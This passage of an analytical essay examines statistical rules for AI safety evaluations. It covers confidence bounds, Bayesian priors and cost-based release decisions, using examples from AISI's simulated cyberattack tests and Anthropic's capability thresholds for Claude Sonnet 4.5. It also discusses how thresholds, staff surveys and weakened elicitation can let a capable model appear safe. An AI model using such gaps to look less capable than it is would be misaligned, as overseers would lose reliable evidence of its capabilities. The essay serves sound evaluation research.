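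The counts alone don't even establish that the second checkpoint was better at this attack. If both checkpoints had the same true completion rate, their nine successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. AISI did have other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

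Ten attempts can be enough for a different threshold. If the developer had promised safeguards for any model that completes the attack at least 5% of the time, 3 successes would have been enough to require them, because the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 8.7%. If the question is whether the model can complete the attack at all, one success answers it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general point that a success in a capability test proves the capability is there, and so sets a minimum for what the model can do.

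An upper bound on a capability is harder to interpret. AISI limited the model to 100 million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. The 65% is therefore an upper bound on the completion rate only at that token limit, and a better-funded attacker might exceed it. The simulation also had no active defenders, which made it easier than many real networks.

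### Showing that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), argue that current evaluations rarely provide rigorous evidence that a model lacks a capability, though they readily show what it can do. They propose the one-sided test above. The threshold is a rate at which the capability would matter for policy, and the evaluator may claim absence only after rejecting the hypothesis that the true rate is at or above it. They derive exact versions of the test for small samples and extend it to allow stopping early and testing many capabilities at once.

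A reanalysis of published data using these tools showed that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, if a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the report may say that it "could not" do the task, but the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. If the accompanying policy treats a 5% success rate as dangerous, the ten failures don't rule out success rates between 5% and 26%. The tests were too small to support their conclusions, but this doesn't imply that any of the models had the capability.

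A developer may need a second margin on top of the statistical one, because a confidence bound allows for an unlucky draw of test tasks but not for later changes to the system. People may improve a model after release, for example by giving it better supporting software. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore treats the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe as conservative only when the developer shows a large margin of safety.

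### A certificate based on an upper bound

Levy and Perl want regulators to adopt the confidence-bound rule. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability, and a developer would get a certificate only if the upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate did not exceed it. An auditor could repeat the test by following the published sampling protocol, without access to the model's internals, and a contrary result would invalidate the certificate. A material update to the model would require a new test against the same limit.

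The worked example is a vision system for automatic emergency braking, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour borrowed from aviation. The test starts with a sample of images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian. For each image, software generates many altered copies, adding effects such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. The test then checks that these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the distribution to estimate the probability of a misclassification. Finally, it averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

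This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, and a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, unlike the exact binomial bound, works for averages of probabilities, but it is very conservative when failures are rare. In the test with 400 prompts, its margin at 95% confidence would be 6.1 percentage points. The upper bound for 14 answers would be 9.6% instead of 5.4%, and even a model that answered none of the prompts would have an upper bound above 5%. A perfect score could pass only if the test had at least 600 prompts, compared with 59 for the exact bound.

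The braking example is far more demanding. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of $10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence. They don't give the result, but the formula requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images even if the estimated failure rate is zero, which is more than anyone could test. They present the example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real braking system to future work. They also acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and may lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

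When researchers changed random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, language models' confidence scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. The formal guarantee does not hold without that distribution, although in one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. Despite these problems, the general rule that the upper bound must be within a publicly set limit is still usable. A developer could apply it to a language model by counting failures and calculating the exact bound.

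### One number for the margin

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, express the same rule as a single index, which they adapted from quality control in manufacturing. For a score that has to be above a limit, the index is

$$C=\frac{\text{mean score}-\text{limit}}{\text{mean score}-\text{lower end of the interval}}.$$

If the lower end of the interval is exactly at the limit, the two distances are equal and the index is 1. An index above 1 means the whole interval clears the limit. Albertini and colleagues get the interval by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 samples from the test results, with replacement, calculate the score for each, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of those scores.

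They tried the method on two industrial systems. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs, and its estimates had to fall within an expert's range for at least 70% of images. It succeeded on 35 of 42 images, or 83%. The interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gave an index of 1.12. They concluded that the company could consider deployment with continued monitoring. The other system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%, and its index was 1.98.

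The deck system passed by a narrow margin, and with 42 images the verdict depends on the type of interval, a technical choice that many plans would leave unstated. The exact two-sided 95% interval for 35 successes in 42 starts at 68.6%, below the limit, so the index would drop to about 0.9. But each end of that interval allows a 2.5% chance of error. An exact one-sided 95% bound, which allows 5%, is about 71%, and the system passes again.

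The fraud system would pass with any of these methods. Its published interval, from 98.55% to 99.67%, is nearly three times as wide as the one the counts imply if each fraud is an independent trial. That narrower interval would run from about 98.9% to 99.3%, which gives an index between 5 and 6.

That range of values shows a drawback of the index. In manufacturing, the denominator usually describes how much the products vary, and it doesn't shrink when an inspector measures more of them. Here it comes from a confidence interval, which does shrink with more measurements. If a developer tests four times as many cases and gets the same score, the index roughly doubles although the system is no better. Albertini and colleagues call an index above 2 excellent, but a high value may only mean that the test was large. They also call anything below 1 unacceptable, which puts a system whose score met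 the limit on thin evidence in the same class as one whose score missed it. The "undecided" outcome keeps those two cases separate.

### Safe models that the rule holds back

The main objection to requiring a bound is that it fails many safe models when data are scarce. With 400 prompts and an acceptance number of 12, a model with a true rate of 3% passes only 58% of the time, compared with 98% under the plain comparison. A model with a true rate of 4%, which is still safe, passes 19% of the time. Priye and colleagues consider this a central problem for certification. In one of their examples, a system with a true error rate of 5%, against a limit of 10%, needs 179 test cases for an 80% chance of a certificate.

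A developer can make a model whose true rate is below the threshold more likely to pass by using a larger test. With 4,000 prompts, the model with a true rate of 4% would pass about 92% of the time. Prompts for a refusal test are cheap, and a company about to release a model to millions of people can probably afford a few thousand. The developer can also aim for a lower true rate, since a model at 2% passes 94% of the time even with 400 prompts. If the plan allows for a second stage of testing, an undecided result need not be final.

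The objection is much stronger where trials are expensive or the threshold is very low. An evaluator would need 59 attempts without a success, using up to 5.9 billion tokens, to show that a model completes AISI's simulated attack less than 5% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* implies that a limit of one failure in a billion would require about 3 billion runs without a failure. That paper reduces the testing needed by proving that most of a program is correct and sampling only the rest. Levy and Perl explain that this is rarely possible for modern AI because exact proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

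In such cases an evaluator who insists on the bound will never clear a model on test results alone, even a safe one. A supporter of the rule can fairly reply that this reflects the evidence, because the data don't show that the model is safe. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a test that no model could pass doesn't help them.

### Why 95%?

The other objection is that the rule replaces one arbitrary number with two. Nothing about AI systems makes 95% the right confidence level. *CORE-RL* used 90% in its example, while Levy and Perl used 99% in theirs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also computed its intervals at 99%, and lists dependence on a user-chosen level as one of the two main limitations of the Clopper-Pearson method.

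The choice of confidence level can decide the result. With 400 prompts and a 5% threshold, the acceptance number is 14 at 90% confidence, 12 at 95% and 10 at 99%. The invented model, with 14 answers, would therefore pass at 90%, where its upper bound is 4.99%, but fail at 95% and 99%. A developer who could choose the level after seeing the count could pick a lower one to pass, so the plan has to fix the level beforehand.

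Comparing the point estimate directly with the threshold still implies a choice of confidence level. With 400 prompts and a 5% threshold, a model whose true rate is exactly 5% passes 47% of the time, which is the same as requiring an upper bound at 53% confidence. Few people would explicitly choose 53% for a serious risk. The 95% convention at least limits the chance of passing a model at or above the threshold to 1 in 20, and anyone who thinks that too lax or too strict can argue for another level. To argue well, they would need to compare the harm of a false pass with the harm of a false fail, neither of which the convention takes into account.

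## The case for Bayesian and cost-based rules

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is to be safe enough and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A 95% confidence bound doesn't directly provide either. The 95% is not the probability that the model is safe, and it stays the same whether wrongly passing the model would embarrass the developer or kill people.

A Bayesian analysis combines the test result with the evaluator's prior beliefs to calculate the probability that the model is safe. Under a cost-based rule, the evaluator then uses this probability to choose the action with the lower expected cost. In 2019, the economist Charles Manski advocated replacing hypothesis tests with this kind of decision theory, as *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) recounts.

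### From a prior to a posterior

The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true rates that describes their beliefs before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result at each of those rates. The evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales so the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, which describes what they should believe after the test.

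For a count of answers, the usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ answers in $n$ prompts, the posterior is proportional to

$$p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\times p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1},$$

which is another beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(a+k,\;b+n-k)$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ act much like counts of earlier answers and refusals, and the evaluator simply adds the new counts to them.

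The simplest prior is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, the uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use uniform priors throughout so that the benchmark results determine the error bars. With this prior, 14 answers and 386 refusals give a posterior of $\text{Beta}(15,387)$, which has a mean of 3.7%. If the prior and the binomial model are reasonable, there is a 90.3% probability that the AI model has a true answer rate below the 5% threshold.

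That leaves a 9.7% probability that the true rate is above 5%, almost the same as the 9.9% from the hypothesis test. They are close because the exact upper confidence bound equals the Bayesian upper bound under a $\text{Beta}(1,0)$ prior, which is very close to the uniform prior. With other priors the two numbers can be far apart.

Under a uniform prior, which sounds neutral, the model is expected to answer half of all restricted queries and has only a 5% chance of being safe. The table compares this prior with three alternatives. The last column shows the largest number of answers for which the model would still be at least 95% likely to be safe.

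| Prior | Average rate expected | Chance of a rate below 5% before the test | Chance after 14 answers in 400 | Most answers allowed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 5% | 90% | 12 |
| Mildly sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 25% | 89% | 12 |
| Strongly sceptical, Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 3% | 61% | 7 |
| Favourable, Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 92% | 96% | 14 |

The mildly sceptical prior gives a higher probability of safety than the uniform prior before the test, but a slightly lower one after it. Most of the uniform prior's probability is on rates above 20%, which 14 answers in 400 easily rule out. The mildly sceptical prior puts more of its probability on rates closer to the threshold, which are harder to exclude. The strongly sceptical prior carries as much weight as 100 earlier prompts with 10 answers, and 400 new prompts are not enough to outweigh it. With 140 answers in 4,000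 prompts, all four priors would give a probability of safety above 99.9%.

### What the two mistakes cost

Suppose a false pass costs $C_1$, a false fail costs $C_2$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the posterior probability that the model is safe is $q$, releasing it has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_1$, and holding it back has an expected cost of $qC_2$. Release is the cheaper choice, or an equally cheap one, when

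$$(1-q)\,C_1\le q\,C_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}.$$

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same rule for approving manufacturing processes. If a developer requires a 95% probability of safety, then $C_1/(C_1+C_2)=0.95$, so the developer is acting as if a false pass ($C_1$) were 19 times as costly as a false fail ($C_2$), even if nobody has estimated either cost.

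With the uniform prior, the hypothetical result justifies release if a false pass is at most 9.3 times as bad as a false fail. The limit is about 27 times with the favourable prior and about 1.5 times with the strongly sceptical one.

| Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Required probability of safety | Most answers allowed in 400 (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 19 |
| 9 times | 90% | 14 |
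| 19 times | 95% | 12 |
| 99 times | 99% | 10 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 7 |

With equal costs, the limit is 19 answers, the same as under the plain comparison. When one type of error costs 9, 19 or 99 times as much as the other, the limits match those for confidence bounds at 90%, 95% and 99% respectively. The earlier rules therefore seem to be cost-based rules with unstated costs, at least for this prior and test size. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly describes simple thresholds and guard bands as implicit approximations to a decision based on relative costs.

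A rough estimate of these costs may be enough, which weakens the objection that nobody knows them. In the table, raising the ratio from 19 to 999 only lowers the limit from 12 answers to 7. A more serious problem is that high ratios require a lot of trust in the test. The chance that the grader is faulty, or that the prompts don't resemble real queries, is probably greater than 1 in 1,000, so a calculated probability of 99.9% is hard to believe.

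The ratio also depends on who estimates the costs. A developer that counts only its own losses will set it too low if outsiders bear most of the harm from a false pass. A public authority could set the ratio instead, much as Levy and Perl want one to set the acceptable failure probability.

Expected cost also has critics. *Statistical Significance Revisited* notes documented weaknesses in expected utility theory, citing 1979 work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their experiments showed that people often don't choose as the theory predicts. This is a good reason to doubt that the theory describes behaviour, but a weaker reason to reject it as a guide for a release decision.

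### When harm grows with the failure rate

The rule with two fixed costs treats a true rate of 5.1% as just as bad as one of 50%. A more general version, which *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) sets out for launching or rolling back a new policy, assigns a loss $L(a,p)$ to each action $a$ at each true rate $p$. The decision-maker averages the loss over the posterior,

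$$R(a)=\int L(a,p)\,\pi(p\mid\text{data})\,dp,$$

and picks the action with the smaller average.

Suppose that releasing the model causes harm $Hp$, proportional to its true rate $p$, and that withholding it loses a fixed benefit $B$. Release is worthwhile when the posterior mean is no more than $B/H$, the rate at which harm and benefit are equal. If the 5% threshold is this break-even rate, the invented model should be released, because its posterior mean is 3.7%. With a uniform prior and 400 prompts, the limit is 19 answers, again the same as under the plain comparison. If harm grows with the square of the rate and the break-even rate is still 5%, the limit falls only to 18.

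If the harm is severe, the break-even rate will be low, and the threshold may already account for the severity. Requiring 95% certainty as well could count the same harm twice. Avoiding this is a stronger reason than simplicity to compare the score directly with the threshold.

Releasing the invented model can be justified even if each percentage point above the 5% threshold does 19 times as much harm as each point below it does good. If the model is unsafe, the posterior implies that its true rate exceeds 5% by only about 0.6 points on average, so the expected harm is small. Release would be justified at ratios up to about 24, compared with 9.3 when harm and benefit do not depend on the distance from the threshold.

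The case for requiring high confidence is strongest if harm jumps at the threshold, or if the threshold is higher than the break-even rate. Harm also may not grow in proportion to the rate. If attackers can retry a query until the model answers, most of the harm may already occur at rates well below 5%. The developer would then need a lower threshold rather than more confidence that the model meets the existing one.

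### Buying more evidence before deciding

A developer that can't yet justify release may be able to pay for more testing. With a uniform prior and fixed costs in a 19-to-1 ratio, the developer should hold back the hypothetical model after 400 prompts. Holding it back has an expected cost of about $0.90\,C_2$, because the model is 90% likely to be safe.

If the developer runs another 400 prompts, it can release the model with up to 29 answers in total, or 15 in the second batch. The posterior probability of staying within that limit is about 58%. The expected cost, including the small chance that the model passes but is unsafe, falls to about $0.48\,C_2$. The developer should therefore run the extra prompts if their cost, including the delay, is less than about 42% of the cost of a false fail.

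When testing could continue for many rounds, the evaluator works backwards, finding the best decision at the last round, then using it to value waiting at the round before, and so on. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) does this for a product trial with ten rounds and a charge for each one. It measures evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the product change works with how probable they are if it doesn't. In the example, the costs make launching attractive on weak evidence, so the company should launch once the factor reaches about 0.42, even though a factor below 1 means the data are more probable if the change doesn't work. The required factor stays roughly constant for six rounds and then declines, because waiting becomes less valuable as the deadline approaches.

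AISI's optstop tool applies a simpler stopping rule to language models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how the tool ends sampling when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving much. Precision is measured by the width of a credible interval, the Bayesian range that contains the true value with a stated probability. In nine trial settings, with the width limited to five percentage points at 97% probability, optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

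Any method that stops early can miss rare successes, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may look incapable for a long time. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

Precision alone doesn't settle a release decision. The 97% credible interval for the invented test runs from about 2% to 6%, which is narrower than five percentage points but still includes the threshold. Under a cost-based rule, an evaluator would keep testing if the prompts are cheap, but would stop much earlier for a model that answered half of its first 40 prompts, because the decision would be obvious even with an imprecise estimate.

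### Bayesian proposals for language-model tests

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian credible intervals or the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian alternative, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The usual normal approximation tends to understate the uncertainty in such small tests. For a single score, their Bayesian method is the beta calculation above. They extend it to compare two models by drawing samples from both posteriors and counting how often one model's rate is higher.

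A Bayesian rule could help with a decision when results are inconclusive, as they were in AISI's simulated network attack. The two checkpoints completed 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, against a hypothetical threshold of 50%. With uniform priors, the probability that the true completion rate is at least 50% is about 11% for the first checkpoint and 73% for the newer one. If wrongly leaving out safeguards were 19 times as bad as adding them unnecessarily, the developer should add them in both cases, because both probabilities exceed the break-even point of 5%.

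The same method gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher completion rate. But it treats the two rates as unrelated before the test, which is odd for two versions of one model. A prior that made similar rates more likely would give a lower probability.

Hierarchical models handle related rates like these. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework for analysing AI evaluations with such models. It criticises thresholds that rely on point estimates. If a model becomes worrying at 25% correct answers, few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, so the paper argues for probabilistic decision criteria.

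Test questions usually belong to groups, such as coding and reasoning, and each group may contain several benchmarks. HiBayES uses partial pooling, which estimates each group's own rate together with a distribution shared by all the groups. This pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the average of the others, while estimates for groups with plenty of data stay close to their observed scores. Estimating every group separately would waste information when some groups are small, and combining all the questions would hide real differences between groups.

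In one demonstration, HiBayES estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate was roughly 66%, midway between the two groups, with an interval wide enough to span both. The simple average would therefore be above a 70% threshold, while the hierarchical estimate would be below it.

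Most of that difference comes from the choice of target quantity. Averaging the two group scores equally would also give about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues partly concede this, although they consider a standard error for that average unreliable. Bayesian methods are more useful when data are scarce. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the framework worked well on GAIA, a test of AI agents in which models always solved some tasks and never solved others.

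Default priors need checking before anyone uses them for a safety threshold. The priors in the coding and reasoning example centre on 50% accuracy and assign less than 1% probability to rates below 5%. They may suit a benchmark of ordinary questions, but an evaluator who used them for a refusal test would start out very pessimistic about a well-trained model.

HiBayES also doesn't include the costs of a false pass and a false fail. Its suggested check, whether a credible interval overlaps the threshold, works much like the confidence-bound rule. The field hasn't settled on Bayesian methods either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a mostly frequentist statistics toolkit, although one of its recommended intervals is Bayesian.

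### Whoever picks the prior picks the answer

The main objection to Bayesian rules is that the choice of prior can decide the result. With a 95% requirement, the invented model qualifies for release under the favourable prior but not under the other three. A developer free to choose the prior would have an obvious reason to prefer the favourable one.

Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that subjective priors are controversial and can introduce bias, which is partly why they use uniform ones. Luettgau and colleagues defend using prior knowledge. Evaluators usually know something about how hard a test is and how similar models performed, and an explicit prior lets others criticise those assumptions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) allows evaluators of language models to reuse earlier evidence "when justified". Evidence that a previous version answered 1 of 50 restricted queries could support something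 like the favourable prior, but only if the new model's safeguards are at least as good.

Evaluators can respond to the objection by publishing the result under several priors. If all the priors lead to the same decision, as they would with 140 answers in 4,000 prompts, the choice of prior hardly matters. In the invented test, the probability of safety ranges from 61% to 96% depending on the prior, so the reader at least learns that the data don't settle the question.

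An evaluator can also publish the strength of the evidence and let readers supply their own prior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* does this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the posterior odds. In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts then divides the odds of being unsafe by almost 14, so a reader who started at even odds would be about 93% confident that the model is safe. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises that reader's confidence only to about 56%.

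Fixing the prior before the test stops the developer from choosing one to fit the result. It also turns the Bayesian rule into an ordinary acceptance number, so outsiders can calculate its error rates without accepting the prior. With the favourable prior's limit of 14 answers, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about 10% of the time, compared with under 4% for the uniform prior's limit of 12. A regulator could reject any prior that makes a false pass too likely. But a developer can still choose a generous prior in advance, so someone independent should set or approve it.

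### The worst prior an assessor can defend

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that protect nuclear plants, have a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support with evidence. They then choose, from the many priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that makes the system look worst.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended this method to tests in which some failures occur. In their setup, the assessor has a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some target, and also knows a floor below which the rate cannot go. They proved that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates, $x_1$ at or below the target and $x_3$ above it. If $L(x)$ is the likelihood of the test result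 at rate $x$, the lowest posterior probability of safety is

$$\frac{\theta L(x_1)}{\theta L(x_1)+(1-\theta)L(x_3)}.$$

For the invented test, suppose the assessor can defend only the claims that the true rate is at least 2% and that it is 80% likely to be no more than 4%. The worst prior consistent with these claims puts the 80% on a rate of exactly 2%, which fits the result less well than any other rate up to 4%. It puts the remaining 20% just above 5%, where the unsafe rates fit best. The probability of safety is then about 64%, well short of 95%.

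Without the 2% floor, the worst prior would move the 80% to a rate close to zero, where 14 answers would be almost impossible, so the probability of safety would drop to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a similar problem when predicting whether software will handle future requests without failing. If the software has failed even once and the prior is too loosely specified, no number of successes can raise the worst-case probability above zero. They argue that this result is not too conservative, because the assessor's evidence is too weak to rule out the worst case.

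Caution can also require much more testing when the method does give a useful answer. In one example, an assessor wants about 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 requests without a failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free requests in testing. Salako and Muhammad then used the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rates, which raised the requirement to 46,861. If one failure occurs during testing, the required totals are 9,229 requests with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst prior.

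Conservative Bayesian inference can require more or less testing than a confidence bound, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the standard method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculated that 69 million would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than humans, while an assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

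The assessor therefore has to justify the 90% figure rather than a full prior. For a car, the evidence might include a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. Language models rarely have such a backup, and a good record from earlier versions may not carry over after retraining. An assessor without strong evidence has to use a low $\theta$ and run a larger test.

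An assessor also can't use one pessimistic prior for every question, because the worst prior depends on the claim, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows. For example, the prior that minimises confidence in a bound is not the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Using the wrong one makes the system look safer than the evidence supports.

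## The case for treating numbers as one input to judgement

A plain comparison, a confidence bound and a posterior probability all start from a test score, so none of them can be better than the test. Some developers and researchers think that no test of the most serious risks is good enough for its score alone to decide whether a model is released. They would use the score to tell when to look more closely, then base the decision on a written argument that draws on all the evidence, including expert opinion and experience with earlier models.

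### Why a score may not settle the decision

Tests of the worst dangers are indirect because an evaluator can't, for example, let someone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, reviews eight companies' tests for biological risk. One common test, ProtocolQA, adds errors to published laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very hard to interpret.

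Tests also become less useful as models improve. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. Two years later, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were close to a perfect score. Once every new model crosses a threshold, the developer has to treat them all as dangerous or find a harder test. A harder test needs a new threshold, and choosing one requires judgement.

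A binding number also gives the developer a reason to improve the number instead of the model. On a refusal test, the developer can train the model on prompts that resemble the test prompts. On a capability test, where a low score permits release, it can put less effort into elicitation. If the score is only one part of the case for release, the developer gains less from doing either.

### Tests that trigger more work

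A number can still be useful without settling the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its early policy around what its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* calls "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing training or deployment if necessary until it could apply those safeguards.

A red-line test measures the dangerous ability itself, but the test may be slow, expensive or hard to repeat. A yellow-line test is an easier version, designed so that any model able to pass the red-line test would also pass this one. For example, a red-line test of whether a model can spread by itself online might require it to register a misspelt version of a company's web address. Only so many misspellings are convincing, so an evaluator who wants to test often could leave that step out of the yellow-line version.

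Let $p_R$ be the model's success rate on the full task and $p_Y$ its rate on the shortened one. Every success on the full task includes a success on the shortened one, so

$$p_R\le p_Y.$$

An upper confidence bound on $p_Y$ is therefore also an upper bound on $p_R$. If a model fails the shortened task 20 times in a row, the 95% upper bound is about 14% for both rates. A high score on the shortened task doesn't give a lower bound on $p_R$, because a model that completes it every time may still fail at the step the evaluator left out.

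Anthropic's early design required a pause when a model crossed a yellow line. The company could resume once it had stronger safeguards or new tests showed that the model was still below the red line. A false alarm therefore leads to some extra testing and delay, which is usually a much smaller setback than cancelling a release. The developer can then set the trigger low enough to miss very few dangerous models.

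The design has two weak points. The inequality above is certain only when one task contains the other. For a collection of different tasks, someone has to judge whether a dangerous model would complete most of them. The trigger also gives no guidance once a model has crossed it, so a developer without a usable red-line test has to rely on other evidence.

### The thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4.5

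Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains an unusually full set of triggers. If the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The lower "checkpoint" was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

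| Test | Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (checkpoint) | Over 50%, averaged over 10 runs | 45.3% |
| Speeding up low-level code | 4 to 100 times faster, depending on the variant | Best run on the hard variant 108.64 times faster, above its threshold |
| Forecasting a time series | Match an expert's solution | Best run on the hard variant just met it |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | Best score 0.85 |
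| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 5.5 times faster on average |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (easy variants) | 1 | Best run 1.302, median well below 1 |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of test cases | Average 81.7% on basic cases, 29.7% on advanced ones |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.514 |
| Staff survey | Under half think it can replace a junior researcher, and median productivity gain below 3 times | 0 of 7, and a median gain of 1.25 times |

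Anthropic did not treat these thresholds as pass marks. It acknowledged the model's gains and described a few of the tasks as saturated and "no longer valid as rule-out evaluations". It then concluded from the research projects and the staff survey that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher.

This is reasonable if the research projects work as a yellow-line test. Anthropic argued that a model that could not do most of them would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher. If that is right, a low score rules out the capability, however well the model did on the narrower tasks. A score above 0.6 would only have required "closer scrutiny".

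But the 0.6 threshold depends on judgement too. The score is an average weighted by each task's quality and its relevance to Anthropic's research, and Anthropic described the line between weak and strong performance as subjective. Anthropic reported a score of 0.514 without a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how likely a rerun would be to cross the threshold. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.507.

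The tests also used different statistics. Anthropic reported the best run for the low-level code and the average for the compiler. The robot result was above the threshold on one of these statistics and below it on the other. Using the best run is the cautious choice for ruling out an ability, and Anthropic was similarly cautious when it included scores from every version of the model it tested during training. But if the plan doesn't fix the statistic in advance, the developer can choose one after seeing the results.

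Anthropic's judgement about the checkpoint was stricter than the score required. The model solved an average of 20.4 of 45 problems, short of the 22.5 needed to reach the checkpoint. But Anthropic considered its models "arguably" there, and had already met the security standard it had planned to have, or nearly have, by then. The score was also weak evidence. If the 45 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval could be as wide as 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% threshold.

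### Asking the staff

For the survey, seven members of Anthropic's technical staff each spent more than two hours trying Sonnet 4.5 on their own research tasks. None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work. Six estimated how much more productive it made them, with answers ranging from 15% to about 100%. Four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than to improvements in the model.

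A staff survey has some advantages over a benchmark. It covers the actual work that the threshold concerns, and staff can notice problems that an automatic grader would miss. It is harder to saturate, because the model would have to do the whole job. Anthropic saw a survey as a possible alternative to building a representative set of research tasks, which might cost more and work less well.

But the threshold was lenient. Three of the seven participants could have said that the model could replace a junior researcher, and the result would still have been "under half". All seven said no, but if they were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who would say yes is still about 35%.

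By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, according to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, most of the autonomy tests were saturated, so the conclusion depended on the survey. He objected that a survey result below the threshold could still leave a large chance that the model had the capability. If a quarter of the staff thought it could automate a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, yet the result would be treated as ruling out the danger.

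His objection is correct. The threshold measures the share of staff who say yes, which is not the probability that the model has the ability. A majority vote is also a strange way to combine their opinions, because the participants do different work, and one who says yes may be the only person who tried the tasks the model does well. It would be better for a single yes to trigger a closer look at that person's evidence.

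Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. His confidence came largely from evidence outside the system card, including the model's similarity to earlier ones and independent measurements of how long a task it could complete. He recommended lowering the threshold, publishing the exact questions and giving the staff at least a week or two of access. He also wanted tasks that take a person a week or more.

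### From preset tests to written arguments

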